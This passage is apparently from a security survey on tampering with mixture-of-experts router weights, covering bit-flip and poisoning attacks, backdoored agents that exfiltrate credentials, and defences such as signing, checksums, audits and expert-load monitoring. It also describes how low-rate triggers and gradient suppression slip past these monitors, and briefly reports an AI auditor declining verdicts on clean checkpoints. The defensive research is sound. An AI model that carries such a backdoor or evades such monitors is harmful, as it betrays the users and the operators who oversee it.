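A malicious publisher can change any weight in the checkpoint, so its best attack is at least as effective as the best attack on the router alone. Limiting the attack to the router can help only if this saves resources or makes the attack harder to notice.

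Retraining only the router may be enough to change what a model does, which could save resources. Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted models to the comment-labelling task with learned prompts and report that retraining only the router recovered most of the improvement. This was a harmless change on one narrow task, but it suggests that a router has more influence over answers than the small accuracy losses under Load Hijack would imply. The routes need to be chosen carefully, however, because the original model regained little of the improvement when they made it use the adapted models' routes.

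Small changes outside the router can also alter a model's behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that adjusts whole weight matrices by training a small set of added numbers, on OLMo-1B, a model with no router. Training 2.1 million numbers, only about twice as many as Mixtral's router holds, raised the model's accuracy on the science questions from 61% to 67%.

The same study suggests that the weights most useful for breaking a model are poor choices for teaching it something new. Training between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's supposed super weights lowered accuracy to about 25%, no better than guessing, while training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. (Most of these supposed super weights were probably only large weights, since Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, and the test with random weights was run only once.)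 A publisher who wanted a subtle backdoor would therefore have little use for super weights, but could still retrain the experts or the attention weights.

Whether a small change is harder to notice than a large one depends on what users check. If the publisher claims the file is the original release, a checksum of the whole file exposes a change of any size. If the publisher presents it as an improved variant, users expect most of the weights to differ, so a large change is not suspicious in itself. Changing only the router helps an attacker in intermediate cases, such as when users verify the experts but not the router, or judge a variant by how much its weights differ from the original's.

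Changing only the router also makes sense when the attacker wants to control where computation runs. An attacker who wants to plant a chosen answer or remove refusals, as in the earlier examples, doesn't need to confine the changes to the router.

No study has measured all the main targets in one model. In the table below, "gap" marks a missing measurement. The figures for routers and whole-model changes come from the attacks and retraining experiments described in earlier sections.

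| Target | Size | Measured effect | Access needed | Evidence of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 1.05 million weights in Mixtral, 12.6 million in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Bit flips aimed at two to six experts made answers a median of 78% longer (Lin and colleagues). A poisoned router sent 92% to 96% of triggered assignments to chosen experts. | Chosen bits in memory, or the checkpoint. Gap: no demonstration of chosen router flips on hardware | Partial. Mixtral stayed accurate while its answers grew longer. The poisoned routers raised ordinary perplexity by 3% to 34%. |
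| Super weights | One to six weights | Zeroing one lowered Llama-7B's average score from 70% to 35% (Yu and colleagues). | Write access to those weights. Gap: no hardware test | None. The model visibly collapses. |
| Super experts | One to ten experts, with about 14 million weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Removal lowered Qwen's average score from 70 to 55 and DeepSeek-R1's from 76 to 2 (Su and colleagues). Two flips took Qwen from 78% to 0% in mathematics (Galil and colleagues). | Write access to a few experts, or to two bits. Gap: no hardware test | None. Gap: no attempt to hide the damage |
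| Whole model | All weights | Retraining with some harmful examples raised OLMoE's unsafe answers from 0% to 62%. A backdoor in all the experts worked on 98% to 100% of triggered inputs. | The whole checkpoint | Gap: no comparison with router-only changes under the same tests |

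## Keeping router weights unaltered after release

An operator who starts with good weights only has to check that they still match the released ones, which is simpler than judging an unfamiliar model. Any difference is an error, whatever its effect on the answers. But the weights pass through several places between the publisher and the processor, and each of the usual protections covers only part of that path.

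### From the publisher to the operator's disk

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Mixtral's weights take up about 747 billion bits, and changing any one of those bits gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

An intruder who replaces a file on a download site can also replace the fingerprint listed beside it. Publishers therefore sign fingerprints with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

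The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has made signing practical for large models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the group's signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in the release and puts one signature on the whole list. NVIDIA uses this format for all the models it hosts in its catalogue.

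Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require users to state whose signature they expect. This matters because a stranger who alters Mixtral's router can validly sign the result. A signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show that the weights were good when the publisher signed them.

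It also protects only the files on the list. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, point out that operators routinely verify weights but often leave the settings and scripts around them poorly protected. Mixtral's configuration file, for instance, sets how many experts run for each token, so someone could edit it to change the routing without altering the router weights. The OpenSSF format can cover such files too.

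### Loading the weights

A signature helps only if someone checks it. NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users check the publisher's signature themselves in a separate step.

Secure boot usually doesn't protect router weights. It has each program that starts a computer verify the next one before handing over control, up to the core of the operating system. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, notes that model weights usually load after this chain and need their own check.

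Router weights can change while they are being loaded into a processor, even if their file has been verified. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants to alter every copy of a router could corrupt the copy in main memory from which several processors load. The file on disk would still match its signature, but a check on the weights that reached each processor would detect the change.

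The publisher's hash may not work for that check, because loading software often compresses the weights or stores them in a different order. In that case, the operator has to compute a new hash of the loaded weights immediately after verifying the file and before running anything else on the machine.

### Memory that corrects errors

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. Suppose the data bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and each of three check bits makes the number of 1s in its group even. The first group contains the first, second and fourth data bits, the second group contains the first, third and fourth, and the third group contains the second, third and fourth.

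If data bit 3 flips, the second and third checks fail. Bit 3 is the only data bit covered by those two checks and not by the first, so the memory flips it back. If bit 1 flips as well, the first and third checks fail instead. That pattern points to bit 2, which was correct, so the memory flips bit 2 and adds a third error.

Real error-correcting memory has an additional check bit that reveals when two bits have flipped, though not which two. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that three or more flips in the same group of bits can defeat this protection. They add that graphics cards with GDDR memory, the type used in the cards that Rowhammer has affected, commonly come with error correction switched off and also let customers switch it off.

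The check bits also can't detect a bad weight that a program wrote deliberately, because the memory calculates matching check bits for whatever it stores. An attacker who uses Rowhammer to gain write access, as in GPUBreach, can therefore rewrite a router without triggering a memory error.

A stronger error-correcting code can repair more bit flips, but its check bits take up space. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) saves space by protecting the highest bits of a model's most fragile layers and hiding the check bits in the lowest bits of its robust ones. A secret key determines which weights share a block, so an attacker without the key can't easily concentrate flips in one block.

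In the version for language models, each block contains four bits from each of 12 weights, and the code can repair 12 errors per block. An attacker who flips the sign of every weight in a block makes 12 errors, so the code can undo any number of sign flips in the protected layers. The method also repaired the damage from SilentStriker, the attack described earlier that produces fluent wrong answers. SilentStriker had lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 70% to 37%, and the repair restored it to 70%.

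Rahaman and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed within about one point of normal when up to 12% of bits flipped at random. They assumed that errors occurred only in the protected layers and not in the check bits. Each block has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits, so at a 12% error rate about six protected bits would be wrong, which the code can repair. If the check bits had errors at the same rate, about 16 bits per block would be wrong, and the repair would usually fail.

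None of the models in these tests has a router. The method might not select a router for protection, because it ranks a language model's layers by the size of their weights or by their effect on its prediction error. Either measure could miss a router whose alteration lengthens answers without changing accuracy, as happened in Mixtral.

### Isolation and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor and its memory that other programs, including the operating system, can't read or write. It can span the main processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor for servers, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them, according to *ExclaveFL* (2024).

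Such hardware also offers attestation. It measures the code and data in the protected area and signs the result, so a remote customer can confirm which program and weights are there. This would expose an operator who secretly loaded a different router. But the result describes the memory only at the moment of measurement, so it would not reveal a bit that flips an hour later.

Isolation stops programs from writing to the protected memory, but Rowhammer changes bits without writing to them. Encrypting the weights doesn't necessarily help. In a common method called counter mode, the hardware decrypts each stored bit by reversing it if a matching secret bit is 1 and leaving it alone if the secret bit is 0. Flipping an encrypted bit therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted weight.

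*Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on small devices, acknowledges this weakness as a "security-critical gap". An attacker who can write to the memory chips could alter weights without being detected. The paper proposes a hash tree as a remedy but leaves it to future work. The hardware would hash each block of weights, then hash those hashes in groups, and so on up to a single root hash in secure storage. It could then verify one block by recalculating only the hashes on the path from that block to the root.

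Physical access is another limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that customers still have to trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that current isolation was not built to withstand sustained attacks by states and other highly capable groups. It proposes a dedicated device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary.

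### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Errors can also arise in the calculation itself, even when every stored weight is correct. Checksums can catch many of them without repeating the work. To score several tokens at once, a model puts their hidden states in the rows of a matrix *H* and multiplies it by the router *W*, written here with one column per expert. The product *Z* = *HW* contains all the scores. If **1**ᵀ is a row of 1s, so that multiplying by it adds up each column of a matrix, then

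(**1**ᵀ*H*)*W* = **1**ᵀ*Z*

Summing the hidden states and then scoring the total gives the same result as scoring each token and then summing the scores.

If two tokens have hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 4), and two experts have router weights (2, 1) and (0, 3), the first token's scores are 4 and 6, and the second's are 10 and 12. The hidden states add up to (4, 6), which scores 14 and 18, and each expert's scores for the two tokens also add up to 14 and 18. If a fault turns the 12 into 13, the second expert's scores add up to 19 instead of 18, and the check fails.

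Now suppose the calculation is correct but someone has changed the second expert's weights from (0, 3) to (0, 5). The first token's scores become 4 and 10 and the second token's become 10 and 20, so the columns add up to 14 and 30. The check uses the same altered weights, so the summed hidden state also scores 14 and 30 and the check passes.

Catching the altered weight requires a reference from the good copy. The two experts' original weights add up to *r* = (2, 4), so each token's scores should add up to *h · r*, which is 10 for the first token and 22 for the second. The original scores match these totals, but the altered scores add up to 14 and 30, so they fail this version of the check.

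For Mixtral, the reference would have 4,096 numbers per layer, as many as the router stores for each expert. The check would miss changes that cancel out in the sum and changes to DeepSeek-V3's selection biases, which the model adds after the multiplication. A hash of all the router's stored numbers would detect both kinds of change.

#### How well checksums work in practice

Computers round their results, so the two sides of the checksum equation rarely match exactly and the check must allow a small difference. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set this tolerance so that about one correct multiplication in a million would cause a false alarm. In bfloat16, the check caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent, 155 of 200 in the sign bit and none of 600 in the lowest bits. Khosla also cites a study in which checksums missed the errors on 14 of 15 faulty production machines.

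Router errors require a tight tolerance because a small change in score can swap experts. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tested this on Mixtral's router alone by flipping bits in its scores. They compared checksums with a quicker method that checks whether any score is too large to be possible, since a score *w · h* can never exceed the length of *w* times the length of *h*.

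In models without routers, the quicker method detected 99% as many faults as checksums did, but in Mixtral's router it detected only 55% as many. A limit on size can miss router errors that change which experts are selected. In the earlier four-expert example, an error that raised the third score from 1.5 to 1.65 changed the selection, but 1.65 is still below the first expert's normal score of 2.0. Altenbernd and colleagues recommend checksums for the router. They injected faults into its scores, not its weights, and did not test routers with more than eight experts.

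In dense models, their checksums slowed the system by 6% to 13%. *V-ABFT* (2026) reports an average of 12% on another type of processor, compared with over 200% for doing every calculation twice. Checking only some layers reduces the work, as in the selective version by Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier. (Its figure of about 31% of the matrix work is a count of operations, not a measured running time.)

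Huang and colleagues chose layers whose output has no more numbers than their input, because layers that shrink the data tend to concentrate errors. Routers easily meet this criterion, but Huang and colleagues did not include any. Mixtral's router, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 8. Both sides of their formula also use the stored weights, so an altered router would still satisfy it.

### Testing the running model with a fixed input

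Another way to find altered weights is to give the model the same test input repeatedly and check whether its output changes. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) stores the numbers that an unaltered copy of the model produces just before it chooses its next token. After each user's request, it runs the test and compares the results with the stored numbers before releasing the answer.

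They flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models without routers. The table shows the ranges across the models. The slowdown applies when a test runs after every request and answers are up to 200 tokens long.

| Length of test input | Flips detected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1–7.7% |
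| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

Most of the bit flips the test missed were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The test also caught every version of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a model ignore its safety training.

After detecting a change, LM-Fix finds the affected layer, then the affected rows and columns, and solves equations to recover the original weights. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, using extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that recovery is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

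The test would probably work less well on a mixture-of-experts model, because a damaged expert affects the result only if the router sends it some of the test tokens. An expert that normally gets 0.3% of tokens, like one of those BadMoE altered, has about a 55% chance of receiving none of 200 test tokens.

The test can also miss changes to the router, even though every token uses it. If a flip changes the score of an expert that the router selects neither before nor after the flip, the layer's output stays the same. The test would be more sensitive if it compared the router's raw scores as well as the model's final output. It would also have to run under identical conditions each time, because even a change in the number of requests handled at once can alter the rounding.

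A test of this kind can detect some attacks that a hash of the weights can't, such as GPUBreach's change to a shared mathematics library, which alters the output but leaves the weights intact. Neither method would reliably detect damage to the stored results of earlier requests, which Yamamoto and Matsuura studied, because the test doesn't necessarily use those results.

### What it costs to guard a router

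Storing a reference SHA-256 hash for each of Mixtral's 32 routers takes 1,024 bytes. With two spare sets of all the routers, at 2.1 megabytes per set, the system could override a damaged set by majority vote.

A service that uses expert parallelism may already keep a copy of the routers on every processor. Comparing these copies would reveal a memory fault in one of them but not a tampered checkpoint, so it doesn't replace verifying the checkpoint file.

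Yamamoto and Matsuura's own defence gives some idea of how much hash checks might slow a model down. They hashed blocks of stored results and checked each block whenever a request reused it. The blocks were about 2.4 megabytes each, slightly larger than all of Mixtral's routers combined. The check caught all 120 flips in the test without a false alarm and had no measurable effect on speed. However, they tested it with one request at a time, on a machine whose main and graphics processors share memory. On an ordinary server, the data would have to move between the two processors, which takes longer.

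If a bit flips after their system checks a block but before it uses that block, the flip goes undetected until the next check. For weights, the interval between checks limits how long an altered router can stay in use. If a system hashes 1 gigabyte per second (a speed assumed for illustration), checking Mixtral's routers would take 2 milliseconds. Doing this every second would occupy the system 0.2% of the time. Checking all 93 gigabytes of the model would take 93 seconds.

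Guarding a router therefore takes few resources, but the saving matters mainly to operators who need to catch changes within seconds. An attack that makes answers longer does little harm in a minute and a half, so checking the entire model every few minutes would limit the damage nearly as well.

### Whether attackers would choose another target

Guarding only the router may lead attackers to target other parts of the model. For example, a check on the router would not have caught the two sign flips that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B, because they were in its super experts.

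Defenders can guard the other critical weights too. Qwen's routers and its three super experts together have about 27 million weights, which take up 54 megabytes, or 0.09% of the model. They could check these weights every second and the other weights every few minutes.

The router tampering that left Mixtral's accuracy almost unchanged is also harder to notice than damage to super experts and super weights. Frequent router checks would cover this tampering.

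This reply is only partly convincing, because attacks such as SilentStriker are also hard to notice, and nobody has a complete list of the weights such attacks could use. Frequent router checks are therefore useful alongside checks of the whole model but are a poor substitute for them. They also fail if the attacker controls the whole computer, since the attacker can then usually rewrite the checking program too. The reference hashes and the checking program need to be somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as a separate machine.

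Lin and colleagues call for defences designed for mixture-of-experts models that would verify the weights and make routing less sensitive to small changes. As of early December 2026, there is no known published system built specifically to keep router weights unaltered. The closest work is Altenbernd and colleagues' test of checksums on Mixtral's router, which covers calculation errors. *Mixture of Routers* (2025) has several routers decide together and cites fault-tolerance theory, but its method is meant to correct poor routing choices and the paper does not address tampering.

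## Auditing a router of unknown origin and spreading its control

If the publisher may be malicious, a valid signature on a checkpoint proves only who signed it. Tampered weights also pass a hash check if the publisher released them that way, so the operator has to evaluate the weights directly.

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model that the publisher started from can compare its weights with the suspect model's. Anyone who can run the suspect model can record which experts it uses on many different inputs. Once the model is in service, its operator can watch for changes in how many tokens each expert receives.

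### Comparing weights with a clean ancestor

Many published models are variants of a well-known open model, so an auditor often has a clean original to compare them with. If the publisher claims to have left the router alone, a single router weight that differs from the original disproves the claim.

Honest fine-tuning also changes routers. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning significantly altered how a model distributed tokens among its experts. When Aleksandrov and colleagues retrained only the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's score at labelling comments rose from 0.46 to 0.80. A large change confined to the router can be a real improvement, so the auditor has to know how much change is normal.

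In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models to act as software agents with a backdoor. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, while carrying out the requested task. As a matched control, they trained a benign version of each model with the same recipe but without the poisoned half of the data.

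They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of values in each weight matrix had moved from the original model's. The statistic is the largest gap between the two distributions' cumulative shares. If 40.0% of the original weights and 40.7% of the new ones are below some value, the gap at that value is 0.007. The table gives the largest result for any matrix.

| Model | Benign version | Backdoored version | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
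|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The backdoored version had moved further in every matrix measured. But the benign 8B model had moved four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so the statistic means little without a control of the same size. The suggested cut-off is a ratio of 1.3, which the 8B model would pass after equal training. A second measure, based on hidden states, caught that model but barely separated the two 4B versions.

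Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one benign version of each model, so they could not estimate a false-alarm rate. The audit also requires the publisher's training recipe, which a malicious publisher could misreport.

The audit was not built for routers, and neither model has one. The largest changes were in matrices called gates, but these gates scale signals inside a feed-forward block rather than choose experts. An auditor could still apply the matched control to a router by fine-tuning the clean ancestor several times and measuring how far its router normally moves. The statistic suits routers less well because it ignores which weight holds which value, and a router's choices depend on which expert each weight belongs to.

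*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a population of clean fine-tunes as its control. Without running the model, the method scores each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by how unusual the weight changes connected with it are. The top-ranked token was often part of the trigger. However, an attacker who knew about the score could suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

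#### A scanner that clears no model

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, which can work with or without a clean ancestor. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activity inside the model, and searches the model's output for dangerous requests, such as a request to download a file. It then rates the model as backdoored, suspicious or clean.

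Tanveer ran it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It rated four of those five as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. It rated no clean model as backdoored, but an operator who accepted only models rated clean would have rejected all 22. Tanveer refined the rules on these same models, so the results aren't an estimate of accuracy on new ones.

When a clean ancestor is available, the scanner also measures how much each row of a weight matrix has changed from it and flags any row whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average. This rule flagged a model with a directly edited backdoor (20.4 standard deviations), one with a backdoor from poisoned data (14.6), and a benign fine-tune (14.1).

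The scanner was not built for routers either. Its strongest rating requires text containing a request for a dangerous action, so it would miss a router that only overloads a processor or lengthens answers. The row comparison looks more useful, because each row of a router belongs to one expert and a flagged row would identify that expert. But its threshold would have to be lowered, because no row in a matrix with *n* rows can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. Tanveer's highest score, 226.27, is the score a single altered row would get in a matrix of 51,200 rows. Mixtral's router has only 8 rows in each layer, so no row's score can reach 2.7, and the current threshold would never flag a row.

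*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports similar trouble in clearing clean models. The researchers asked two AI systems to inspect 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints without a clean ancestor to compare them with. GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but it declined to give a verdict on nearly every clean checkpoint. The edits changed ordinary neurons, not routers.

### Probing the router with varied inputs

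Recording the router's choices requires running the suspect model, preferably along with its ancestor on the same prompts. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes a convenient way to summarize the results, which is to count how often the model used each expert on a prompt and divide by the total for that layer. For a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, this gives a signature of 1,024 numbers per prompt. Comparing the two models' signatures on prompts in many languages and subjects could show, for instance, that the suspect model has stopped using an expert that its ancestor used often.

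Such probing can find a router that misbehaves all the time or on a whole category of input, but a secret trigger is much harder to find. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows 2.4 billion two-token triggers. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take 28 days, and testing all three-token triggers would take nearly 3,800 years. Without the trigger, the poisoned routers in Load Hijack distributed work almost normally.

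Ordinary variation between untampered models can also hide small effects of tampering. Tanveer compared two GPT-2 models fine-tuned identically except for the random seed. Their predictions differed about 3,770 times as much as those of an original Phi-2 and a backdoored version did when the trigger was absent. The comparison is rough because the two pairs use different models, but it suggests that a backdoored model can resemble the original more closely than two untampered variants resemble each other.

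Pallakonda and colleagues found one way to expose a backdoor without its trigger. When they made the model choose its words much more randomly, the backdoored agents produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the benign version never produced it in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers recognised the command because they had planted it, and a router that only redirects work would have no such recognisable text to reveal.

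Some designs would give auditors better records. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) proposes a model that keeps a ledger of what its routing contributed, but warns against treating the ledger as a guarantee of safety.

### Watching expert loads in service

A monitor doesn't need to know the trigger if triggered requests change the load enough to notice. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 for each token, as OLMoE does. With even use, each expert processes 8/64, or 12.5%, of the tokens. A common way to measure concentration, which *DBES* (2026) uses to study specialisation, is

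C = Σ pᵢ ln(N pᵢ)

where *N* is the number of experts and pᵢ is expert *i*'s share of all assignments. Each token makes 8 assignments, so pᵢ is the expert's share of tokens divided by 8. *C* is 0 when use is even, and reaches its maximum of ln 8, or 2.08, when every token goes to the same eight experts.

Now suppose all the traffic is about programming. Eight specialists each process 25% of the tokens, and the other 56 experts each process 10.7%. When a trigger appears, a tampered router sends 94% of assignments to eight targeted experts, none of them specialists, and spreads the rest evenly.

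| Traffic | Tokens reaching each specialist | Tokens reaching each targeted expert | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even use | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Programming, no trigger | 25.0% | 10.7% | 0.058 |
| Trigger in 1% of traffic | 24.8% | 11.5% | 0.056 |
| Trigger in 10% of traffic | 22.6% | 19.0% | 0.067 |
| Trigger in all traffic | 0.9% | 94.0% | 1.74 |

An alarm that sounds when *C* stays above 0.2 for several minutes would catch the sustained attack without being set off by the programmers. It would miss a trigger that appears in 1% of the traffic, which lowers *C* slightly because the targeted experts were less busy than the specialists. At 10%, *C* is still close to normal, but the targeted experts' load has nearly doubled, so comparing each expert's load with its usual level would work better than using a single average.

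Scoring each request separately would keep ordinary traffic from diluting the signal, but short requests always look concentrated. A single token uses exactly eight experts, so it scores the maximum of 2.08 even if nothing is wrong.

#### How uneven honest traffic is

Real loads can be very uneven, and the unevenness varies between layers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *CRAFT* that the busiest expert in one layer of DeepSeek-R1 received over 27 times the average load. Because the model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, that expert processed about 84% of all tokens. In another layer, the busiest expert received only about 2.5 times the average. A single alarm threshold for all layers would either trigger constantly in the first layer or miss a large change in the second.

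Loads also shift over time. *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp changes between subjects and between consecutive batches on the same subject. *MoEntwine* (2025) reports that the balance between processors settles when all requests are of one kind, such as mathematics, and drifts as the mix changes. An operator therefore needs a baseline for each layer and type of traffic, ideally recorded from the clean ancestor, because one recorded from the suspect model may already include the tampering.

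#### A test on a tampered router

Zhang and colleagues tested a load monitor on Mixtral against Load Hijack, an attack they had developed. They divided the experts among four processors and counted assignments over batches of 24 prompts. The monitor raised an alarm if the busiest processor had more than 1.3 times the average load. The ratio was 1.04 in ordinary traffic and 3.78 when every prompt contained the trigger.

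When 10% of prompts contained the trigger, the ratio was 1.21 and the monitor missed the attack. It caught the attack at 20% and 30%. Based on the paper's other figures, it should start catching the attack at about 13%.

The threshold of 1.3 worked because ordinary traffic in the test was almost perfectly balanced. In the larger systems that Wei and colleagues studied, the busiest processor had 1.30 to 4.01 times the average load without any tampering, so the same threshold would have triggered the alarm almost constantly.

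An alarm doesn't prove tampering either, since hostile prompts like those Huang and colleagues devised in *RepetitionCurse* can overload experts in an unaltered model. Replaying the suspicious prompts on the clean ancestor would help distinguish tampering from hostile prompts. If the ancestor's experts are overloaded too, the prompts are the likely cause.

Collecting the counts requires little access. *RouteScan* (2026) shows that an operator can infer each expert's load from activity on the graphics processor, without reading prompts or answers. It uses these loads to detect harmful requests, not tampering. The records are still sensitive, since *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) warns that patterns of expert use can reveal what data a model was fine-tuned on.

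Load monitoring also misses attacks that hardly change the load. For backdoors like the one in *SilentCall*, checking what the agent does makes more sense. Pallakonda and colleagues screened each command before it ran. The screen caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The malicious commands were all copies of one command, so the result doesn't show how well the screen handles others. But the screen would work equally well whether the backdoor was in the router, the experts or anywhere else.

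### Restoring or retraining the router

An operator who suspects tampering can replace the router with the one from the model's clean ancestor. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this means copying about 25 megabytes. If the publisher changed only the router, as in Load Hijack, the replacement restores the original model exactly. If the publisher also fine-tuned the experts for a legitimate purpose, the old router may work less well with them, and nobody appears to have measured how much performance the replacement would lose.

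An operator without a clean copy can retrain the router. Zhang and colleagues retrained their poisoned Mixtral's router on ordinary text, without using the trigger, and included the usual training term that encourages even use of experts. The targeted experts' share of triggered work then fell from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost exactly the original level. Retraining took 2.8 hours, compared with 8.5 hours for the poisoning.

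Retraining removed the attack but only part of the damage. It lowered Mixtral's perplexity on ordinary web text from 12.20 to 11.15, about a third of the way back to the original 9.10. Restoring the original router would have undone the whole increase.

This is the only repair here that researchers have tested on a router-only attack. They tested it on one model, against an attack that was not designed to survive it. Success against one backdoor is weak evidence about others, as *TARE* (2026) shows. Fine-tuning on clean data left one set of backdoors working 1.5% of the time on average, but another set still worked 36.9% of the time.

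Neither kind of repair helps if the backdoor is in the experts. BadMoE's backdoor was in two altered experts, and restoring the router would not change them. *RASET* found that keeping routing close to the original still left altered experts in place to answer harmful requests. Methods that retrain experts, such as RASA and SEAL, address that part of the problem.

### Letting several routers decide

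Another approach is to make the model less dependent on any one router. In *Mixture of Routers*, several sub-routers each score all the experts. A main router gives each sub-router a weight, and the model adds up the weighted scores and uses the experts with the highest totals.

The researchers tested this design on Llama-2-7B, with small trained additions as the experts. With two sub-routers, average accuracy on six language tasks rose from 84.6% to 85.6%, and training took just under 5% longer. With four, accuracy was 84.7% and training took nearly 8% longer. The model also used its experts more evenly, but they did not test whether the design resists tampering.

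The design still has a single point of control, because anyone who alters the main router can give nearly all the weight to one sub-router. A weighted sum also includes a faulty sub-router's scores, whereas in a majority vote among three, the other two can outvote it.

To justify having several routers, the paper cites a formula from reliability theory. If each of *n* components works with probability *R*, the chance that at least one works is

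1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

If three routers each independently work 90% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%. But one working router isn't enough when the routers decide jointly. If at least two of the three have to work, the chance is 97.2%.

Both figures hold only if the routers fail independently, and routers trained on the same poisoned data do not. Suppose each still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a shared flaw that affects all three. The chance that at least one works drops to 95.0%, and adding more routers can't raise it above that. If a publisher has deliberately poisoned all three, the extra routers add no protection.

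Copies of the router still help against random memory errors, but protection against a malicious publisher requires a router with a different origin. An operator could train one on its own data, with the experts frozen, and investigate the inputs that the new router and the publisher's router send to different experts.

Even several independently trained routers could make the same mistake, because a router learns from the experts it chooses between. In MoEvil, the attack described earlier, an honest developer trained the router on clean data and it still favoured the poisoned expert.

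### Moving experts between processors

Operators of large services already move experts between processors for speed. They can put heavily used experts on the same processor as lightly used ones, or copy the most heavily used experts to several processors and divide the tokens among the copies.

Load Hijack depends on the targeted experts staying together on one processor, so moving or copying them should weaken it. Zhang and colleagues excluded services that do this from their threat model, and nobody has tested the defence.

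The system's reaction time would matter. Common balancers periodically rearrange experts based on past loads. Wei and colleagues found that this can worsen the imbalance when the load changes, as it would whenever an occasional trigger appeared. Their system, UltraEP, copies experts after the router has chosen them for the current batch. It lowered the busiest processor's load to between 1.01 and 1.04 times the average and ran at 94.3% of the speed that perfect balance would allow. They tested its speed under normal loads, without tampering.

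Copies of experts take up memory. The most widely used balancer puts at least one extra expert per layer on every processor. Zhao and colleagues found that going beyond 16 copies per layer barely improved balance. In one Qwen3 model with 94 layers, an extra expert in every layer would take up 3.3 gigabytes on each processor. UltraEP reduces this to 36 megabytes by reusing the same space for each layer, but it needs dozens of processors with very fast connections between them.

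Moving experts between processors spreads the work, but the router still determines which experts process each token, so this would not fix wrong answers, missing refusals or endless repetition. It could also hide tampering from a monitor that counts work per processor. An operator who uses both a balancer and such a monitor should therefore count each expert's tokens before the balancer divides them up.
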